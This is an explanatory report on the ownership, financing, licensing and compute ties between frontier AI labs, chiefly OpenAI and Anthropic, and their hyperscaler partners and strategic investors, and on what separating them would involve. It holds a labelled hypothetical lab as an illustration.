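# Separating frontier AI labs from their cloud parents and strategic investors

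## What ties a frontier lab to a cloud company, and what counts as separating them?

A frontier lab is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are companies in their own right. Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, is a unit of Google, whose parent is Alphabet. All of these labs depend on hyperscalers, the handful of companies that run data centres at the largest scale. The main hyperscalers are Amazon, Microsoft and Google; the research group Epoch AI also counts Meta and sometimes Oracle. A hyperscaler may rent machines to a lab, invest in it, sell its models or own it outright, and often does several of these at once. A proposal to "separate" a lab from its cloud company is therefore unclear unless it specifies which of these ties it would cut.

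A lab needs a hyperscaler above all for compute, the processing capacity that trains and runs AI models. Compute comes from accelerators, chips built for AI work that do far more calculations in parallel than the general-purpose processor in a laptop. Nvidia sells the best-known kind, the graphics processing unit or GPU, while Google designs its own, the TPU, and Amazon designs Trainium. Training a model means adjusting its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its outputs. Anyone who has the finished weights can run the model with suitable software and chips. Weights are data, so a lab can copy them to another building, but accelerators fill whole data centres and need fast networks between them, cooling and a great deal of power.

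Labs rent computing because training models is so expensive. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission, examined Microsoft's deals with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic. One of the cloud companies had said that a trained model's quality is limited mostly by the amount of compute. In April 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the cost of training a model at close to $1 billion and expected it to reach $5 billion or $10 billion within two years. Spending has since gone well past that. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and another $2.4 billion on serving customers. Using the same filing, Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s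 IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, put the half-year compute bill at $8.9 billion, presumably because Kahn's figure includes more than compute. By either figure, research accounts for most of the bill, so a lab needs the machines long before it has a product to pay for them.

Hyperscalers had the machines and the cash to buy more. Microsoft's capital spending reached $19 billion in a single quarter of 2024, nearly all of it for cloud and AI. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. It also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all of their compute from hyperscalers and other cloud providers. In a funding announcement posted on the website of GIC, a Singaporean state investor, Anthropic listed up to five gigawatts of new capacity from Amazon and another five from Google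 and the chip company Broadcom; a large nuclear reactor produces about one gigawatt.

### The five ties

The simplest tie is ownership that gives the cloud company control of the lab. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for a reported price of more than $500 million, and the lab has been part of the group ever since. Such a lab doesn't need a contract with an outside compute supplier, and Epoch AI presumes that Google DeepMind mostly uses compute that its parent owns.

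Financing is a looser tie. A cloud company can buy shares in a lab without controlling it, or lend to it through a convertible note, a loan that the lender can turn into shares on agreed terms. Amazon has done both with Anthropic. People in the industry call a shareholder or lender a strategic investor if it also supplies the lab, sells the lab's products or competes with it.

Compute contracts tie the lab to the cloud company as a customer. The large ones usually include a minimum-spend commitment, a promise to pay a set sum whether or not the lab uses the capacity. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, reported from Anthropic's prospectus that the company has promised Amazon at least $110 billion on such terms between May 2026 and April 2036. Financing and compute contracts often come together. FTC staff called it "circular spending"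 when the lab returns a large part of the investor's money as cloud fees. They also found that one cloud company, in an internal list of reasons for a partnership, had put the prospect of a large spending commitment first.

An IP licence is permission to use a lab's models, code or methods without owning them. It can be exclusive, which shuts others out, or non-exclusive. Microsoft, for example, has a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. FTC staff found that several of the partnerships gave the cloud company access to such core technology, in some cases with a right to test or sell it.

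The big cloud companies also sell labs' models. Each runs a marketplace where business customers can use models from many companies and pay through their existing accounts, and the cloud company keeps a fee. In 2023 these marketplaces brought in only 11% of Anthropic's revenue, but Lichtenberg reported that their share had risen to about 44% for January to September 2026. At least one contract that FTC staff read also in effect stopped a lab from releasing a new model on its own service before the partner's cloud had it.

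These ties vary independently. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, Amazon held 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, worth about $308 billion together at the offer price. Both held non-voting stock, which carries a claim on the company's value but ordinarily no say in running it. Amazon's contracts and marketplace give it far more leverage than its stake does over what Anthropic can do in the short term.

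SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also trains the Grok models, shows the opposite arrangement. Anthropic agreed to pay it $1.25 billion a month for computing through May 2029, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026), and either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice. At the full rate, Anthropic would pay SpaceX $7.5 billion every half-year, compared with the $9 billion to $12 billion it spent on all its computing in the first half of 2026. SpaceX trains Grok in one of the two data centres where it rents capacity to Anthropic, according to its filing, quoted by Willison (2026). It could therefore take a large block of capacity away from a competitor within about three months, without owning any Anthropic shares. The notice clause also lets Anthropic leave SpaceX far more easily than it could leave Amazon, although the two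 contracts are similar in size.

### Four degrees of separation

"Separation" can mean at least four changes, which differ a good deal in cost and in what they leave standing.

Ending exclusivity requires the least change. The cloud company stops being the sole supplier, seller or licensee, and everything else can stay the same. OpenAI and Microsoft did this in April 2026. Under their amended agreement (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI may sell its products on any cloud and Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive, but Microsoft keeps the licence, its shareholding and a share of OpenAI's revenue through 2030. Two companies can make such a change by signing a document, without moving any machines or finding a buyer.

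Removing the investor's ownership means that the cloud company sells or surrenders its shares and notes. If the lab is a unit of a larger company, as Google DeepMind is, it means a carve-out, in which the parent gives up the unit along with the staff, assets and contracts it needs to operate alone. Selling shares can change who votes. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its non-voting stock generally converts to voting stock when the holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer, so if a regulator made Amazon sell, shareholders who can vote would replace one who can't. A sale of shares also doesn't by itself cancel a promise to buy $110 billion of cloud services.

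A lab can also separate its operations, with its own managers, staff, systems and records, and a cloud company that can neither direct its work nor observe it. This would have to end arrangements like those FTC staff found. Employees of one partner could work inside the other's teams, and one company called such people "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. At least one cloud company could view weekly revenue trends. Microsoft gave up its observer's seat on OpenAI's board in 2024, but an OpenAI spokesperson said that the lab would keep sharing information with Microsoft. Outsiders will find this degree of separation the hardest to check, since a lab can have a separate name, board and share register while its engineers share a building and a code base with the investor's. A carved-out lab would probably also need transitional services from its former parent, such as networks,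 security or payroll, for a fixed time after the split.

The last and most expensive change is to give the lab its own computing capacity. A strict test would be whether it could keep training and serving models if every hyperscaler stopped supplying it. Anthropic plans to set up its own data centres, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). It is still far from having its own capacity. In the first half of 2026 it spent $482 million on property and equipment, and by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Global Data Center Hub, a trade newsletter, interprets this to mean that Anthropic rents its chips, buildings and power. A lab's "own data centre" can thus be a building that it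 designs and runs but that someone else paid for.

A lab that leaves its cloud provider can also become tied to whoever finances its hardware. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that $42 billion of notes from Broadcom cover Anthropic's rent on chips, at 9% interest that compounds instead of falling due in cash. That may well be a better deal than a cloud contract, but it is still a debt to a supplier.

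A lab can make some of these changes without the others. Halden, an invented lab, has yearly revenue of $20 billion. A hyperscaler used to own 30% of it and had the sole right to host its models. Halden has since bought back the shares, ended the exclusive deal and sent the hyperscaler's engineers back, so a newspaper could fairly call it independent. But it still trains all its models in the hyperscaler's data centres, under a contract that requires it to pay $9 billion a year for eight more years. The hyperscaler's marketplace brings in $9 billion of Halden's yearly revenue. An old licence also lets the hyperscaler run Halden's models from its own copy of the weights until 2032.

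If half of Halden's customers left, its revenue would fall to $10 billion and the bill would still be $9 billion. If Halden's board agreed to join a new organisation, the hyperscaler could no longer vote against the plan, but it would keep the weights it already has, and Halden would bring no machines with it. Conversely, a lab could run its own data centres while a cloud company owns a third of its voting shares and appoints two of its directors.

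### Why separate them, and why not

How much separation is enough depends on what it is for. One reason to separate them is competition. A cloud company with a stake in one lab might hold back compute from that lab's rivals, and it can use what it learns about its partner's models and customers to build competing products. FTC staff listed these as possibilities to watch. They did not find that anyone had broken the law, and they left the effect on competition to a fuller analysis. Lina Khan, who opened the FTC inquiry as the agency's chair, told Axios in November 2026 that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators had worried about.

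Another reason is the lab's own independence. According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its cloud partners may prioritize their own computing needs or those of other customers, including Anthropic's competitors. Companies write such warnings broadly to protect themselves if investors later sue, so the passage is good evidence of a conflict but not of harm so far.

A more demanding reason for separation is to place the lab in a joint international project, which several states would set up to develop frontier AI together. The states would want the lab's decisions, weights and machines under the project's authority. A company that kept shares, a working licence or the right to stop supply would still have some private control over what the states meant to control jointly. Renting from several clouds on fair terms might satisfy a competition authority, but it probably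 would not be enough for a joint project unless the project also had some authority over the cloud companies.

A practical objection to separation is that the cloud company supplies money and capacity that the lab cannot find elsewhere. The argument about money has become weaker for Anthropic. Amazon and Google have put in roughly $51 billion, but the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz estimates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the lab had $131 billion on hand in October 2026, and Lichtenberg put the proceeds of its listing at a further $81.3 billion. Even so, Mowshowitz estimates its compute commitments at about $800 billion, which it can meet only if revenue keeps growing fast.

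The part about capacity is harder to answer, because a lab that broke with one hyperscaler would most likely have to rent from another for at least the next few years. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operating accelerators at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half. But most of the rest also belongs to the hyperscalers, which need it for their own products and other customers.

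## What does Microsoft still hold in OpenAI after the 2025 and 2026 renegotiations?

OpenAI has come closer than any other frontier lab to separating from its cloud company, and it and Microsoft negotiated the change themselves. In agreements of 28 October 2025 and 27 April 2026, Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights but kept its stake, licence and revenue share. It also seems to have kept OpenAI's order for $250 billion of cloud services.

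### The terms before October 2025

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026), and Microsoft's Azure became the lab's only cloud provider. In September 2020 Microsoft also took an exclusive licence to GPT-3, then OpenAI's most capable language model. OpenAI continued to sell access to GPT-3 through its API, which let other companies' software send requests to the model and receive answers, but only Microsoft could access the underlying model and build it into its own products. Microsoft later raised its funding commitment to $13 billion and had paid $11.9 billion of it by June 2026, according to CentrumXP, a Polish technology site.

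In January 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI replaced Azure's exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity with a right of first refusal. OpenAI could then rent capacity elsewhere, but only after giving Microsoft the chance to supply it.

One unusual term concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI had publicly defined as a system that does most economically valuable cognitive tasks at least as well as a human. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and that observers thought it might use such a declaration to end or change Microsoft's rights. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would make the declaration early. The clause therefore gave OpenAI a possible way to leave the partnership without anyone else's consent, which it could use as leverage in negotiations even if it never declared AGI.

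The table shows what happened to each of Microsoft's rights. The October 2025 terms come from a joint announcement that OpenAI (2025) published, and the April 2026 terms come from OpenAI's announcement of the amended agreement.

| Right | Before October 2025 | From 28 October 2025 | From 27 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stake | 32.5% of the for-profit company, leaving out the latest funding rounds | About 27%, worth about $135 billion | Microsoft remains a major shareholder |
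| Licence | Exclusive, but at risk if OpenAI declared AGI | Exclusive until AGI; rights to models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI | Non-exclusive, through 2032 |
| Cloud exclusivity | Azure only; looser for new capacity from January 2025 | API on Azure only until AGI, except for US national security customers | Any cloud, but new products go to Azure first |
| Right of first refusal on computing | Microsoft had one from January 2025 | Ended | None |
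| Revenue share | Each company paid the other | OpenAI pays until a panel verifies AGI, with payments over a longer period | OpenAI pays through 2030, up to a cap; Microsoft stops paying |
| AGI clause | OpenAI alone could declare AGI | An independent expert panel must verify the declaration | OpenAI's payments no longer depend on its technology |

### How much of OpenAI Microsoft owns

With the October agreement, OpenAI's business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a social mission as well as profit. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation stayed in control, as Mohamed reported in *Ahead of AGI, Microsoft and OpenAI Redefine Their Partnership* (2025). At the end of 2025, the Foundation held about $140.2 billion of equity and another $26.8 billion of rights to shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*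 (2026). Microsoft's $135 billion stake was of similar value but did not give it control.

The 27% figure for Microsoft's stake is probably out of date. CentrumXP still gives 27% and $135 billion in its account of Microsoft's filing for the year to June 2026, but those are the October 2025 figures, and OpenAI has sold many shares since. It raised $122 billion in March 2026 from Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon and about two dozen others, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). In November it reportedly raised another $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, with up to $9 billion more to follow.

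By a rough calculation, Microsoft probably owns a little under a quarter of OpenAI, unless much of the money from the March sale has yet to arrive. At November's valuation, that stake is worth roughly $300 billion. Microsoft's 27% was worth $135 billion in October 2025, which puts the whole company at $500 billion. If OpenAI was worth at least that much before the March sale, and no more than November's $1.25 trillion after it, the March investors bought between 10% and 20% of the company. An owner of 27% who bought nothing would have dropped to between 22% and 24%, and the November sale would have taken off less than half a percentage point more. Microsoft did buy some shares in March, but to stay at 27% it would have needed about $33 billion of them, nearly three times what it had paid in since 2019.

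Very little of this value is on Microsoft's books. Microsoft uses the equity method for OpenAI, so it records its share of the lab's profits and losses and ignores the market price. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to US regulators, lists all its equity-method investments at a combined $12.0 billion. If a regulator or a treaty forced Microsoft to sell, the sale would therefore produce a very large accounting gain. Microsoft would more likely object to losing future growth, or to the price a forced seller gets.

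### Rights to the weights and rights to the methods

The October agreement divided OpenAI's intellectual property by how long Microsoft may use it. Research IP means the confidential methods that OpenAI uses to develop its models and systems. Microsoft's right to use these methods was to end when the expert panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI said that research IP does not include model architecture, weights, inference code, fine-tuning code, or anything related to data-centre hardware and software, and that Microsoft keeps its rights to all of these.

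Architecture is the design of the network that the weights belong to. Inference code runs the finished model on large numbers of chips, and fine-tuning code trains it further for a particular use. With all of these, Microsoft can run an OpenAI model, adapt it and sell it without much help from OpenAI, but it would not know how OpenAI trained the model. If OpenAI releases a model in 2029 and Microsoft's right to research IP runs out at the end of 2030, Microsoft could still offer that model to customers in 2031, fine-tune it for a bank and move it onto a new chip, but it would have to work out for itself how to train a successor.

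Research IP also includes models that OpenAI intends only for research or internal use, an exception that could matter a good deal. If OpenAI kept its best model in-house, Microsoft would have a claim on it only for as long as the research right lasted. The exception is hard to reconcile with the rule that weights are not research IP, since internal models also have weights. The order of the sentences suggests that the exception takes precedence, but the contract itself is not public.

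Microsoft uses these rights. On its April 2026 earnings call, it described "innovating on OpenAI IP" to lower its costs, with examples from its Copilot assistant. In July, it told investors that its own chip, Maia 200, was running OpenAI's models, which would be hard to do well without access to the models and the code that runs them. The 10-K also describes rights to OpenAI's IP "including models and infrastructure" for integration into Microsoft's products, so the infrastructure rights apparently survived the April amendment.

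The October agreement limited Microsoft's ability to use OpenAI's technology to overtake OpenAI. If Microsoft used the technology to develop AGI before anyone had declared AGI, the resulting models would be subject to compute thresholds. The companies described the thresholds as much larger than the systems that trained the leading models of the time, so the limit probably didn't restrict Microsoft much in 2025.

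### What changed in April 2026

Microsoft's exclusivity came under strain before it ended. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest in OpenAI and became the exclusive outside distributor of Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing teams of AI agents. Microsoft and OpenAI issued a joint statement that day that their own agreement had not changed. Microsoft's licence was still exclusive, and Azure was still the only cloud for OpenAI's "stateless" APIs, which keep no memory between requests. Frontier would stay on Azure even though Amazon would distribute it, and Azure would also host any stateless requests that came out of Amazon's work with OpenAI.

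That arrangement lasted two months. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) reports that Microsoft had suggested it might dispute the Amazon deal but took no legal action, and that the April agreement seemed to permit what was already happening. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, OpenAI can now give other companies rights like Microsoft's, as well as sell on any cloud. This is the most useful change for anyone who wants to bring OpenAI into a new organisation.

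OpenAI's products still ship first on Azure "unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities". Read literally, OpenAI may go elsewhere first only if Microsoft is both unable and unwilling. Foley and The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology* both replace the companies' "and" with "or", which would free OpenAI if Microsoft were either unable or unwilling. That may well be what the companies meant, but lawyers could dispute it.

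Both accounts also treat the AGI clause as gone. It clearly no longer applies to the revenue share, which runs through 2030 regardless of OpenAI's technical progress, but its status for research IP is less clear. Microsoft's right to OpenAI's research methods also depended on the panel's verdict, and the April announcement contains nothing about research IP or the panel. The companies may have dropped the condition, kept it, or ended Microsoft's right to the research IP.

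The published terms also don't specify whether Microsoft can keep using OpenAI's models after 2032. A licence "through 2032" would ordinarily require Microsoft to stop using all the models when the term ends, including those it received years earlier, but contracts often let a licensee keep what it already has and only cut off new deliveries. The right to keep a 2027 model might be worth little by then, but it could be worth a great deal for a model delivered in late 2032 or for older models that Microsoft has built into its office software. The companies have not published the percentage of revenue that OpenAI pays or the cap on total payments, which could end them well before 2030 if it is low.

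### What each side paid

In October 2025, OpenAI needed a deal more urgently than Microsoft did. It could not restructure without Microsoft's agreement, and it stood to lose up to $10 billion of funding if it did not finish by the end of the year, according to the news article *OpenAI has an AGI problem*. Microsoft supported the restructuring and gave up its right of first refusal. It also let OpenAI develop products with other companies and release some open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

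In exchange, OpenAI promised to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services. It also extended Microsoft's rights to 2032, even if AGI arrives before then, and gave up the power to declare by itself that AGI had been reached. Microsoft became free to pursue AGI alone or with others. OpenAI gets computing for the $250 billion, and it needs a great deal of computing anyway, but it can no longer spend that money with a cheaper or better provider.

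The right of first refusal had probably become less valuable to Microsoft. CIO Dive reported that the company already expected to be short of capacity until at least the middle of 2026, and its finance chief, Amy Hood, said revenue could have been higher with more machines. A right to supply every new data centre is of limited use to a company that cannot build them fast enough. According to CRN's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, chief executive Satya Nadella also told analysts that he did not want a business in which all the demand was for one kind of service, and that he felt better the day after turning some of it down. Nadella may have been playing down the loss of the right, but the shortage of capacity was real.

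Microsoft gave up more than OpenAI in April 2026, and its shares fell about 3% on the day. Microsoft gained by no longer paying OpenAI a share of what it earned from reselling OpenAI's products, and a declaration of AGI could no longer end its income from OpenAI. OpenAI got a cap on its payments to Microsoft and permission to do what it had already promised Amazon, but it lost whatever bargaining power the AGI clause still gave it. The April announcement doesn't mention the $250 billion commitment, but CentrumXP's account of the annual filing treats it as still in force.

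### Did OpenAI's dependence fall, or did it spread?

OpenAI now has many more partners. Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in February 2026, and OpenAI planned to use two gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips, according to Foley. The Next Web reports that OpenAI also expanded its $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud by $100 billion over eight years. OpenAI also began renting cloud capacity from Google in the summer of 2025.

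SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, and Oracle, a software and cloud company, announced the Stargate data-centre project with OpenAI in January 2025. They said Stargate intended to invest $500 billion over four years, though that statement is not a contract. Nvidia signed a letter of intent in September 2025 to invest up to $100 billion as OpenAI deployed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, and it later bought shares in the March 2026 round. OpenAI has also designed its own accelerator with Broadcom for running models.

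OpenAI depends less on Microsoft than it did in 2022, in the sense that none of these companies can now stop it the way Microsoft could have then. If Microsoft cut off access to Azure, OpenAI would lose a large part of its capacity, but it has contracts with other clouds, and its engineers know how to use them. It can also make its suppliers compete for its business.

OpenAI has nonetheless become more dependent on outside computing and money. Deutscher cites a July 2026 report in The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI had more than $665 billion of chip and data-centre commitments. If that total includes the $250 billion for Microsoft and the $138 billion for Amazon in full, the two make up more than half of it. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of September, so the commitments equal roughly 13 years of sales at that rate. They will fall due over several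 years, and OpenAI expects to grow, but until it does, it will need investors to cover part of the cost.

Several of those investors are also suppliers. Amazon's deal involves the same circular spending as Microsoft's, and Nvidia owns shares in a company that buys its chips. OpenAI has gone from one strategic investor to several, each with less power over it. This is an improvement for a lab that wants to stay independent, but it might make it harder for a joint international project to take over OpenAI along with its computing, because the project would have to deal with several companies instead of one.

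### Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI

Microsoft has also come to depend on OpenAI as a customer. *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026), citing the annual filing, reports that Microsoft took in $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, including the revenue share. That was about 7% of the $331.8 billion total revenue in Microsoft's 10-K. At the end of June, OpenAI also owed Microsoft $6.0 billion, equal to a quarter of the year's revenue from OpenAI.

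The figure has since risen fast. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, reports from Microsoft's next quarterly filing that OpenAI brought in $10 billion in the three months to September, about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue. That is more than Microsoft earned from either its Xbox games business or search and advertising. At that rate, $40 billion a year, OpenAI would take more than six years to meet its $250 billion Azure commitment, even if every payment counted toward it.

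The commitment makes up much of Microsoft's backlog of commercial contracts, which stood at $392 billion at the end of September 2025, according to CRN. Three months later, after the October agreement, the backlog was $625 billion, and Foley reports that OpenAI accounted for 45% of it, or about $281 billion. By June 2026 it had reached $678 billion. Doubts about OpenAI's finances are therefore a reason to worry about Microsoft's. In early December 2026 Microsoft's shares fell more than 3% after a report that OpenAI's annualised revenue had stalled below its internal target, according to International Business Times' *Microsoft Shares Slide 3% as Report OpenAI Is Missing Revenue Targets* (2026).

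It is harder to judge how much losing OpenAI's technology would hurt Microsoft. Microsoft states in its 10-K that its research and product development do not materially depend on any single licence. Companies routinely include such statements, and this one covers product development, not revenue. Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, cites an analysis of Microsoft's filings that traces about 70% of its AI revenue to OpenAI. The percentage depends on what counts as AI revenue, but it would have to be much lower to suggest that this revenue doesn't rely heavily on OpenAI.

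Microsoft is building replacements for OpenAI's models under the name MAI. Microsoft told investors that by April 2026 these models were generating images in Bing and PowerPoint. It planned to use another to transcribe speech in Teams, and it had begun selling MAI models to companies such as Shutterstock. Image generation and transcription are narrower jobs than those customers use OpenAI's most capable models for. For those broader jobs, Microsoft can also turn to Anthropic, in which it has invested. Constellation Research's *Microsoft Azure Q4 revenue surges 41%, tops $100 billion in annual revenue* puts its gain on that stake at $3.2 billion in a single quarter. Foley's colleague David Berry, an analyst, thinks Microsoft is reducing its exposure to OpenAI. That may be true of its products, but its revenue from OpenAI was still growing in the autumn of 2026.

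## What binds Anthropic to Amazon, Google and its other suppliers?

Anthropic sells Claude on the three largest clouds and rents computing from at least half a dozen companies, but no partner has the kind of exclusive rights that Microsoft once had over OpenAI. Several of these companies also own Anthropic's shares, lend it money or sell its models. Anthropic described these ties in a registration statement, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. It filed the first version on 26 October 2026, amended versions on 2 and 10 November, and a final prospectus when it listed later that month. Some figures changed between versions, so press accounts of the same contract sometimes differ.

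### Who owns the shares, and who votes

Amazon's 14.6% and Google's 13.4% stakes are all non-voting Class N stock. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of this class as primarily strategic business partners. The Class A shares sold to the public have one vote each, while Class N holders can vote only where the law requires it. Delaware law, for instance, generally lets a class of shareholders vote on a charter change that would damage its rights.

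More suppliers became shareholders at the listing. Anthropic (2026) announced that it had sold about $26.0 billion of Class N stock to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC at $83 a share, the same price the public paid. All seven make chips or rent out computing. Google bought about $10 billion of the stock, according to Lichtenberg. The public offering brought Anthropic another $91.6 billion, more than the $81.3 billion first reported, because the underwriters used their option to buy extra shares.

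Anthropic's seven co-founders set up a company that holds a single Class F share, which always has 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of some directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects and removes the other directors, who make up a majority of the board. Neither the Class F share nor the Trust's special stock has any claim on the company's value. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely, that they and the employees together can overrule the Trust, and that the Trust will take over once enough founders have left. Rijo found in the exhibits to the filing that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, also votes the shares of two charities, which gave him that right irrevocably.

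If Amazon had to sell its shares, they would generally gain votes. This wouldn't threaten the founders' control, because the Class F share has 50.1% of the votes however many other shares can vote. The buyers would split the remaining 49.9% with the existing Class A holders.

### The caps and Amazon's notes

Anthropic's agreements limit how much of the company its two largest investors may own. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) puts the limits at 12% for Amazon and 14.99% for Google, and reports that each investor can waive its own. The waiver is an important correction to Fortune (2026), which in June, before the filing, described Google's limit as a hard cap. A cap that Google can lift does little to protect Anthropic from Google. It may instead serve the investor, for example by keeping its holding below the size that would attract competition or accounting scrutiny.

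Amazon owns 14.6% despite a cap of 12%, probably because the two percentages use different share counts. If Amazon's 1.94 billion shares are 14.6% of the company, there are about 13 billion shares in total, but the $1.5 trillion valuation that newspapers reported at $83 a share implies about 18 billion. The larger count presumably includes shares that Anthropic has promised to employees and lenders but not yet issued. If the cap uses a similarly broad count, Amazon's stake could be below 12% under the contract even though it is 14.6% in the prospectus.

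The cap matters because Amazon holds convertible notes as well as shares. By the October filing, $6.2 billion of these interest-free notes had not converted because the extra shares would have taken Amazon over its limit. Lichtenberg, citing the final prospectus, reports that full conversion would raise Amazon's holding to about 3.48 billion shares, or 23.6% of the company. Anthropic has become so much more valuable since it issued the notes that, at the offer price, the additional shares would be worth about $128 billion, at least twenty times what Amazon lent for them.

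*Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's filings with those of its partners. Its figures imply that at the end of September Amazon held preferred stock equal to 1.64 billion ordinary shares and convertible notes equal to another 1.84 billion. Amazon had 1.94 billion shares after the listing, so it probably converted notes for about 300 million shares and kept the rest. It chose not to waive its cap for the listing. Unless the agreements restrict when it can waive the cap, Amazon could decide on its own to increase its stake to almost a quarter of Anthropic, though presumably still without a vote.

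Anyone who wanted to end Amazon's ownership would therefore have to buy out or cancel the notes as well as the shares, and the two companies don't agree on what the notes are worth. Cape Fear Advisors found that on 30 September Anthropic valued them at $130.5 billion and Amazon valued them at $146.2 billion. Some difference is normal, because a borrower takes its own credit into account in its estimate, but $15.7 billion would be a large gap to settle in a forced sale.

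### What Anthropic has promised to pay

The table gives the main cloud contracts, with terms from Zinner's and Lichtenberg's accounts of the filings. SpaceXAI is the AI subsidiary of SpaceX.

| Supplier | Commitment | Term | How Anthropic can leave early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract and fails to put it right |
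| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and fails to put it right |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | To May 2033 | After a serious breach; it can also cancel capacity that Microsoft never delivered |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in January and March 2027 |

Anthropic's minimum spending with Google was $114.5 billion in the October filing and rose by $6.8 billion in the amendment a week later, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). In its May funding statement on GIC's website, Anthropic still called Amazon its primary cloud provider and training partner. Google is now the larger supplier by minimum spending, averaging about $16.5 billion a year against Amazon's $11 billion.

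The Google and Amazon contracts allow some adjustments and exceptions, but if Anthropic had used only $80 billion of Amazon's services by April 2036, it would ordinarily owe the other $30 billion without receiving services in return. Neither a fall in demand nor a better offer from another cloud would entitle Anthropic to end the contract. Anthropic has some protection against late delivery. According to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, Anthropic pays only as the clouds hand over capacity, so it doesn't pay in advance for a data centre that never opens.

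The adjustments and exceptions are hard to judge because the three cloud contracts are not among the 33 exhibits to the October filing, according to Rijo's list. The exhibits do include the financing agreements and a chip lease. Outsiders have only Anthropic's summary of the grounds for ending the cloud contracts.

A lab could avoid such promises, and stay easier to separate from its suppliers, by renting computing for short periods, but it would probably pay more per hour. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing, which it said cost significantly more than similar capacity under its multi-year contracts. It also took a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations. Both contributed to its move from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, on revenue of $17.0 billion.

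Anthropic left the total of its commitments blank in its October filing. In the first amendment to that filing, it reported about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That equals roughly 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, about the same ratio as OpenAI's. In the October filing, Anthropic also expected to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for Google TPUs to be delivered between 2028 and 2031. It left that estimate out of its table of commitments because the amount depends on how much capacity is delivered and on what terms.

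At the end of June, Anthropic's customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of future revenue, much less than Anthropic has promised its suppliers. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by use, and many of them can cut back or leave at little or no notice, according to Kahn. Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year deals with minimum commitments, which would pass some of the risk on to them.

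Some suppliers depend on Anthropic much more than others. Cape Fear Advisors calculated the yearly value of each commitment as a share of the supplier's revenue: 1.5% for Amazon, 2.1% for Microsoft, about 4% for Alphabet, about 39% for Broadcom and 63% for SpaceX. If Anthropic stopped paying, Amazon would lose little of its revenue, though its shares would fall in value. SpaceX would lose one of its main sources of income.

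### The SpaceXAI agreements

The $1.25 billion a month that Bloomberg reported earlier in 2026 covered only part of what Anthropic would rent from SpaceX. According to Zinner, the agreements in the registration statement would cost about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. Anthropic spent about $2 billion a month on all its computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year. That spending has since grown, but SpaceXAI must still be among its largest suppliers.

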